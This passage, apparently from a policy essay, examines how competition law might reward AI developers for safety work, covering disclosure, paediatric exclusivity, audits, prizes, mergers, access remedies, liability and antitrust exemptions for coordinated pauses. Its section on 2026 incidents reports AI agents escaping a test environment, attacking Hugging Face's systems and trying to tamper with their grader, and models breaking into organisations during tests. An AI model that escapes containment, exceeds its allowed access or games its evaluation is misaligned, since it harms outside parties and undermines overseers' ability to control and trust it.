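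Disclosure can also mislead in the opposite direction, by making a careful developer look bad. Suppose that in one year developer A has ten incidents, finds eight and publishes them all. Developer B has twenty, finds five because it monitors less, and publishes three. On the public record, B looks more than twice as safe as A, although it had twice as many incidents. To correct for this, an authority could ask who noticed each incident first. A developer that keeps hearing about its incidents from the victims probably isn't watching its models closely, even if it publishes few incidents.

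### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a set of hacking exercises called ExploitGym. Holland & Knight report that about 1,200 AI agents escaped their closed environment and that hundreds of them attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 95 per cent of the 1,200 ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and tried to compromise the system that was grading them. A score is poor evidence when the agents being tested are willing to tamper with the grading.

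Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found four days later that its own agents had probably carried it out. This suggests weak monitoring, at least of that exercise. But OpenAI then published a detailed account, and METR published an independent investigation of how the agents behaved, so the public knows more about this failure than about most others.

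Anthropic has a stronger reputation for care and sells to regulated industries partly on that basis. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. The break-ins dated back to April. A customer who relied on that reputation would not have expected them and could not have known about them for more than three months.

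This evidence does not show which company is more careful. Anthropic may have had fewer or less serious incidents than OpenAI, and both companies chose to publish. An accident also doesn't prove that a developer cut corners, because a developer can make a mistake in a well-intentioned test. Both companies' accidents happened in tests of hacking ability. A developer like B that skipped those tests could not have had the same accidents, so its record would look cleaner because it had done less testing.

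The rest of the industry is harder to judge. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta but not at Google. An authority shouldn't conclude from this that Google is the safest of the four. Google might have had fewer incidents, found fewer, published fewer, or received less attention. To find out, an authority would need to see how each company monitors its agents and what that monitoring has found.

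California law also probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack. Nobody appears to have been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The agents did try to interfere with their grading, but they did so during a test meant to draw out hacking, and lawyers could dispute whether that counts as a test designed to provoke deception. An authority that relied only on mandatory reports might therefore have missed the most important incident of the year.

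### How often a finding would be wrong

Suppose that 30 per cent of leading developers cut corners and that an authority has a test which is right 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the developer cut corners. Of 100 leaders, the test would flag 24 of the 30 that cut corners and 14 of the 70 careful ones. Only 24 of the 38 flagged developers, or 63 per cent, would have cut corners. An authority that acted on a single flag would therefore punish a careful developer, the kind it hoped to encourage, more than a third of the time.

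A second test helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both tests would then flag about 19 of the 30 developers that cut corners and about 3 of the 70 careful ones, so 87 per cent of the developers flagged twice would have cut corners. But if the regulator required two flags, 11 of the 30 would escape instead of 6.

Real tests are rarely independent. Two evaluators may use the same public benchmarks, rely on the same documents from the developer, or examine the same specially prepared version of the model. A model that recognises one test may recognise the other. Evaluators also increasingly use AI models to grade answers, and different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues found that on one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent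 of the time.

If the second test repeats the first one's result, right or wrong, in half of all cases, two flags are correct only 72 per cent of the time. The table also shows how much a flag's accuracy depends on the share of leaders that cut corners, which nobody knows.

| Share of leaders that cut corners | One flag is right | Two independent flags are right | Two flags are right if the second test repeats the first half the time |
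|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 40% |
| 30% | 63% | 87% | 72% |
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 86% |

If cutting corners is rare, even two independent flags leave a 36 per cent chance that the developer did nothing wrong. One flag could justify asking for documents, but it would be a poor basis for a penalty or for deciding whether to tolerate a lead.

An authority can combine different kinds of evidence so that they are less likely to all be wrong at once. A safety score may be wrong because the model detected the test, but that wouldn't affect a computer log showing that B ended its tests ten weeks early. If the log is incomplete, a former tester could fill the gap, but might have a grudge against B. If B falsified its logs, it might also have misled its outside evaluators, and these sources could all be wrong together.

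## Rules that tie tolerance to proven safety

An authority that can't be sure which market leaders cut corners on safety can still announce in advance what a developer must prove and what it will get in return. The United States has made drug companies this kind of offer since 1997.

### Six more months for testing drugs in children

Doctors used to give children many medicines that companies had tested only in adults. A company that already sold a drug to adults had little to gain from a trial in children, who were usually a small part of the market. Congress responded with a reward called paediatric exclusivity. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sends a company a written request for specific studies. If the company carries them out as requested, the FDA holds back generic copies of the drug for six more months, for adults as well as children. The company earns the extension even if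 the drug doesn't work in children, so it doesn't lose the reward by reporting a disappointing result.

Paediatric exclusivity is the closest precedent for rewarding a careful AI developer, because it pays for safety work that most buyers don't need. A drugmaker that studies its drug in children gets six more months of market exclusivity. Adults and their insurers pay the higher price during those months, and children benefit from the studies. Under a similar reward in AI, hospitals and banks could end up paying for tests that protect a town's water supply.

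In *Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (2007), Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated what companies gained from the extension on nine drugs that earned it between 2002 and 2004. The median cost of the trials was about $12 million, and the median net return was about $134 million. Net returns ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million.

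Michael Sinha and colleagues (2018) examined a later and larger group, the 54 drugs that earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. The trials had become more expensive, at a median of $36.4 million. For the 48 drugs with financial data, the median net return was $176 million, and the typical company made a net return of nearly seven times what it spent. Both studies cover only companies that completed the trials, so they cannot show how small a reward would have been enough.

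Returns vary so much because the reward depends on the drug's sales rather than on how much children need the study. The example below uses invented figures.

| | Blood-pressure drug | Drug for a rare infection |
|---|---|---|
| Children who would benefit from the study | 2,000 | 50,000 |
| Cost of the study | $20 million | $20 million |
| Profit from six more months without generics | $400 million | $8 million |

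A company interested only in money would study the first drug and ignore the second. It might also wait until the patent had nearly run out, because the six months are added at the end. By then, children may have been taking the drug for years. Congress has since filled some of these gaps with a 2002 law that provided for public funding of studies on older drugs with no patent left to extend, and a 2003 law that required companies to test many new drugs in children.

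An AI version would have the same bias towards large sellers. Developer A would earn far more than a small developer for running identical tests, even if the small developer's model was more dangerous. The six months also have no obvious equivalent, because no law keeps rivals out of A's market until a fixed date. An authority could promise to leave A's prices alone, but that promise would be worth only the expected loss it prevents. If a European authority had a one-in-ten chance of forcing price cuts that cost A $300 million, the promise would be worth about $30 million, which would not pay for $200 million of tests.

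### A presumption of lawfulness after an audit

An authority could instead presume that a developer's conduct is lawful as long as the developer keeps passing outside audits. No competition authority appears to offer AI developers this, but other laws use the idea. The EU's AI Act presumes that a company meets certain requirements if it follows officially recognised European standards. In the United States, a website that follows an FTC-approved industry programme counts as complying with children's privacy rules. In 2021 the FTC removed one of these programmes from its list after warning that the programme might not be monitoring its members properly.

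The presumption should cover only conduct related to safety. It could protect A's high margin from a European excessive-pricing case, or support A's decision not to connect an insecure tool to its system. It shouldn't protect a five-year exclusive contract with a hospital, because passing an audit doesn't show that shutting out rivals makes anyone safer. Opponents should also be able to rebut the presumption with evidence, such as logs showing that A ended its tests early.

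The best argument for this option is that it could make a developer's profit depend on protecting outsiders. The product in the example of Shapiro's formula costs 10 to make carefully. Suppose carelessness has a one-in-five chance of being discovered. If customers don't mind harm to outsiders and discovery costs the developer only 5 per cent of its future profit, the price must be 50 to keep the developer careful. If discovery also ends the presumption, and the total loss rises to half of future profit, a price of 14 is enough.

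An American authority would have trouble using this approach. Section 2 of the Sherman Act already lets a monopolist charge what it likes, so a court could not make A's freedom to set prices conditional on proven safety. Congress would first have to create a benefit that could be made conditional. In 2025 a California bill, SB 813, proposed such a benefit outside competition law by offering developers certified by private bodies some protection in lawsuits over harm.

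The authority needs audits it can trust, but it doesn't need to test models itself. Auditors that developers choose and pay may be too lenient. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The risk of losing its licence gives an assessor a reason not to approve careless work. Authorities may also hesitate to withdraw the presumption from a company that supplies most hospitals. If A expects them to hesitate, the threat of withdrawal will not keep it careful.

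### Prizes and public purchasing

A government that wants more safety work could pay for it directly. It would then not need to tolerate high prices, and it could base the reward on how much the work protects people instead of how much the developer sells.

Public bodies have paid for results before. In 2025 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, gave $4 million to the winner of a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, and the finalists were to release their systems for anyone to use. Five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries. A manufacturer received money only if its vaccine met a set standard and countries wanted it, so the sponsors did not have to guess which company would succeed.

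Suppose a set of tests costs each developer $30 million and prevents $120 million of expected harm to households from its model. A government could pay $40 million to every developer that completes the tests. With five developers, it would spend $200 million and prevent $600 million of expected harm, if the harm from each model is separate. It should not pay only the first to finish, because a single large prize would give developers the same reason to hurry that Gan found in the commercial race.

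To set the payment, the government has to describe the work it wants and estimate its value to outsiders. It doesn't need to know why hospitals chose A or whether B's lead was fair. But developers will aim for whatever earns the money, so a prize for a high score on a known test may produce a model that does well on that test and remains dangerous in other ways. The government will also pay for some work that careful developers would have done anyway. If A would have run the tests without the prize, the $40 million it receives adds to its profit without making anyone safer.

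Public purchasing has a smaller upfront cost, because the government is buying AI systems anyway. Public hospitals could require the ten weeks of tests in every contract and pay a price that covers them. It would be better for them to accept any developer that passes, because an exclusive contract would make the requirement another reward for coming first. A public buyer's interests can also conflict with those of outsiders, as they did in the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic.

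### Publishing safety methods

A could tell its rivals how it tests models while keeping its capability research secret. People would then get some protection from A's safety work even if their hospital or bank uses another developer's model. Volvo made a similar choice in 1959, when it let other carmakers use its new three-point seat belt while still competing with them on everything else.

AI developers already cooperate a little on safety. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain the limit. His longer paper lists further options, including reports of near misses, shared computing power for safety work and, most ambitiously, models that developers build together for testing. The Frontier Model Forum,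 an industry body, runs an information-sharing scheme for its six members. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* points out that these don't include SpaceXAI or smaller developers.

How much A would lose by publishing depends on how it spent its money. If $40 million of A's $200 million went to inventing the tests and $160 million to running them and waiting, a rival that copied the methods would still have to spend $160 million. A would keep most of its advantage over any rival unwilling to do that. But if the amounts were reversed, rivals could catch up for $40 million, and A would have much less reason to invent the next set of tests. A government could address this by paying A for the methods or by letting it keep them secret for a year before publishing.

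Officials would also have to separate safety methods from capability methods, which is sometimes impossible because some methods, such as training a model on people's preferences, improve both. Some safety methods are dangerous to publish. Test questions that reveal whether a model can plan an attack on a water company would help an attacker choose a model, so developers should share them only with people they have vetted.

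Sharing can slow safety work. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and their trade association over pollution controls. The companies had agreed in the 1950s to share their patents on this equipment without charging royalties. The government alleged that they had also agreed not to compete in developing it and to install it only on agreed dates. They settled the case without admitting wrongdoing. AI developers that share test methods should therefore remain free to test more than the others and to advertise that they do.

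### Mergers that promise more safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues argue that developers would race less if there were fewer of them. If that is right, an authority might let A buy Developer C. The authority would have to predict that the merged company would test more carefully than A and C would separately, and would still do so years later.

American courts can't accept less competition in exchange for safety on their own, because the Supreme Court held in *Philadelphia National Bank* that such choices belong to Congress. Under a law Congress passed in 1966, regulators may approve a bank merger that reduces competition if its benefits to the community clearly outweigh the harm. Congress could write a similar exception for AI safety.

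A British case shows how such an exception can go wrong. In 2008 Lloyds TSB agreed to buy HBOS, a rival bank close to collapse. The Office of Fair Trading, then the competition authority, thought the merger could substantially reduce competition in several markets, including mortgages and current accounts. The government approved it anyway to protect the stability of the financial system. HBOS's bad loans then caused such large losses that the government had to rescue the combined bank and ended up owning about 43 per cent of it. HBOS might have failed without the merger, so the decision wasn't necessarily wrong. But the merger didn't remove the danger that had justified it, and it left Britain with fewer large banks.

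An AI merger would be just as difficult to undo. Before approving one, an authority should ask whether A could bring the same benefit by licensing its tests to C. If it could, the merger isn't needed for safety. Under ordinary merger law, safety can also count against a merger. If A and C are the only developers careful enough for hospitals, a merger would leave hospitals with one acceptable supplier and remove a reason for it to stay careful. The European Commission overhauled its merger guidelines in 2026 for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026).

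OpenAI promises in its charter that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping it. This would have some of the effects of a merger. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Felstead notes that a promise to stop competing might count as a decision by one company, but that helping a rival would presumably need the rival's consent and could become an illegal agreement. The charter gives no measurable way to decide which projects qualify.

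### Giving rivals access safely

A court may order a market leader that has shut out its rivals to give them access to something they need. In AI, such an order could make the public less safe, so the court would have to choose carefully what the leader must share.

In September 2025, in the American case against Google's search monopoly, Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some of its search data, but only with "qualified competitors". These competitors must meet data-security standards and pose no risk to national security. A court could use the same approach with A, starting with the remedies that spread the least capability.

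| Remedy | What rivals gain | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| End exclusive contracts | A chance to sell to A's hospitals | Very little |
| Let hospitals move their records and settings | Customers who can switch more easily | Leaks during the move |
| Connect rivals' tools to A's system | A way to sell alongside A | An insecure tool |
| Let rivals buy use of A's model on equal terms | A model to build products on | Misuse and copying |
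| Hand over the model itself | Nearly all of A's capability | Nobody can recall the copies |

The fourth remedy is riskier than it looks, because a company can copy much of what a model does by asking it many questions and training another model on the answers, a technique called distillation. The copy doesn't reliably keep the original's safeguards. According to Just Security, Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, has testified that American models used to lead foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation has helped shrink the lead to four to six months. A court that ordered A to serve its rivals would therefore have to let A watch for copying and cut off any rival it caught. A might then falsely accuse its strongest competitor, so an independent technical committee should review each refusal.

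The first two remedies will often be enough. If A kept hospitals with five-year contracts, ending the contracts deals with the offence directly. But these remedies are too weak if A's advantage comes from something a new supplier can't reproduce, such as years of exclusive hospital data. The court would then have to consider the riskier remedies.

### Minimum standards and liability

The options so far try to reward A or limit what A does with its lead, whereas a legal minimum would restrict what B can do. If every developer had to run the ten weeks of tests, B would have to break the law to gain ten weeks by skipping them, and fewer leads would come from skipped tests. A competition authority could then apply its ordinary rules to most leaders without investigating how they tested their models. A minimum could also make up for some of the training that the provider in Tsoy's model leaves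 undone because its customers keep part of the benefit.

The penalty has to make skipping the tests unprofitable. If a ten-week head start is worth $100 million to B and an inspector would catch B one time in four, B has a financial reason to run the tests only if the penalty is more than $400 million. Illinois's maximum of $1 million for a first violation wouldn't deter B even if B was certain to be caught.

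Congress has considered stronger powers. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would face audits that depend on their revenue and resources, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", WLRN reports. A suspension could cost a company like B far more than a fine, but an official might struggle to prove imminent danger just by showing that B had skipped some tests. A revised outline published on 19 November 2026 would set a federal minimum and generally let states match or exceed it, according to Kasanmascheff in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

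Senators have discussed a more flexible standard. The commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and could send government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). A flexible standard can keep up with new kinds of test better than a fixed ten-week period, but it leaves developers less certain about what they must do. Reuters could not find out what would count as reasonable.

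Tam reports in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the federal proposals for mandatory safeguards had become law by late November. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). That is well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, and President Trump has suggested that existing powers are adequate.

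Liability would make developers pay for harm after it happens. The AI LEAD Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin, would treat AI systems as products so that injured people could bring product-liability claims, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*. The government would not have to decide in advance how many weeks of testing are enough. If B expects to pay for the damage when its model helps an intruder cut off a town's water, it has a reason to work out for itself how much testing it needs.

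This fails when investigators can't trace the attack to B's model, or when the damage is more than B can pay. A company worth $5 billion has no more financial reason to avoid causing $100 billion of harm than $10 billion. American nuclear law reduces this problem by requiring operators of large reactors to carry insurance and to pay into a common fund if an accident at any of these reactors costs more than its insurance covers. Each operator therefore has some reason to care how safely the others work. An AI fund could have the same effect, though only a handful of frontier developers would share the cost.

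### Permission to slow down together

Developers could also agree to run the ten weeks of tests, if the law allowed it. When Amodei called for coordination in September 2026, he acknowledged that some of it would need government mediation or antitrust waivers. He had in mind much more than exchanging safety information. According to Holland & Knight, developers in democratic countries might agree that a model able to break into computer systems at a certain rate must pass specified safety checks before anyone develops it further. They might also limit the computing power used for training, or how far AI systems may improve other AI systems.

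Lawyers treat these ideas very differently from an exchange of safety data. A promise not to develop a product looks like a cartel's agreement to restrict output, which American courts usually condemn without considering any justification. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) applies this to a proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which a developer whose model fails a danger test stops work and others with similar models stop too. If each developer decides for itself whether to stop, the proposal carries little legal risk but probably has little effect. A formal agreement would work better but carry much more legal risk. As a middle option, each developer could sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which would decide when they must stop. A plaintiff would use the commitments, checks and penalties that make a pause work to prove an illegal agreement.

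Existing law offers only partial protection. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to consider the effects of joint research before condemning it, and can limit damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. But it excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead suggests a narrow, temporary exception for pauses that reduce a specific risk. New Justice Department guidance might follow a 2014 statement on sharing information about cyberattacks. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* points out that the statement concerned technical data and doesn't settle whether companies may coordinate release dates. Guidance also wouldn't stop state governments from suing.

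The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill from Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks, would provide more protection. Both senators presented it as a defence against foreign theft of American technology, Banks in an announcement titled *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026). But the bill covers much more than theft. It would exempt companies from antitrust law when they share information and help each other with serious AI security risks, or when they agree to delay or limit the training, testing or release of AI to reduce those risks. The risks include weapons, damage to critical infrastructure, and AI that people can no longer control. They could include a danger to a town's water supply, but probably not a chatbot that invents account balances.

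If A, B and C wanted to delay their models by ten weeks under the bill, they would first have to send the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division written notice naming the risk and describing the delay. They would not have to wait for approval. If hospitals later sued over the delay, the developers would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that any purpose other than addressing the risk was insubstantial. An email in which B's sales team welcomed the chance to raise prices could be enough to lose the exemption.

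If a court accepted the developers' proof, it would not weigh the hospitals' losses against the gain in safety, a comparison American judges cannot make under *Professional Engineers*. The attorney general could still stop the delay by showing that it was likely to increase the risks overall, for example by letting a foreign developer overtake the three companies.

Just Security's article argues that these conditions make abuse highly unlikely. Its writers have an interest in the bill, since their institute developed an earlier proposal and advised the sponsors' offices. The bill has weaknesses, as it sets no maximum length for a delay and doesn't require developers to spend the time on safety work. The notice stays secret, so hospitals might never learn why a model was late. The bill explicitly excludes price-fixing, boycotts and monopolisation from the exemption for sharing information,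 but has no such clause for agreed delays. An agreement to fix prices would fail the test of purpose anyway. A delay that mainly hurt a smaller rival would be harder to judge, especially if the larger companies sincerely thought the rival was careless.

The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Judiciary Committee (wtfvote.us, *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws*, 2026). Earlier in the year, senators had also got a narrow exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill at one stage of the negotiations (Gold, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, 2026). In late November lawmakers were still negotiating that bill and hoped to pass it by the end of the year. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and if the exemption hasn't passed by then, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. *Trump Admin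 Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, which is more than the bill offers. Enforcers have been sceptical of any exemption.

Letting developers coordinate could still remove the main safety argument for tolerating one dominant developer, which is that only a company with a long lead can wait without being overtaken. If A, B and C all wait ten weeks, none loses its place, and A can be careful without special protection. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is far lower when all three labs follow the common rule than when one slows down alone. Hospitals would also keep three suppliers, provided the developers kept competing on price and quality.

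The agreement would work only while its members stayed ahead of everyone outside it. If foreign developers are four to six months behind, as Meserole estimates, a ten-week delay would leave the members ahead, but a one-year delay would not. The bill also allows developers to wait but does not require it, and B, which gains most from releasing early, has the least reason to sign. Felstead thinks the cleanest solution is a law that requires developers to stop when a model crosses a set danger threshold. Companies that obey such a law are not conspiring, so they would need no antitrust exemption, and B would have to stop as well.
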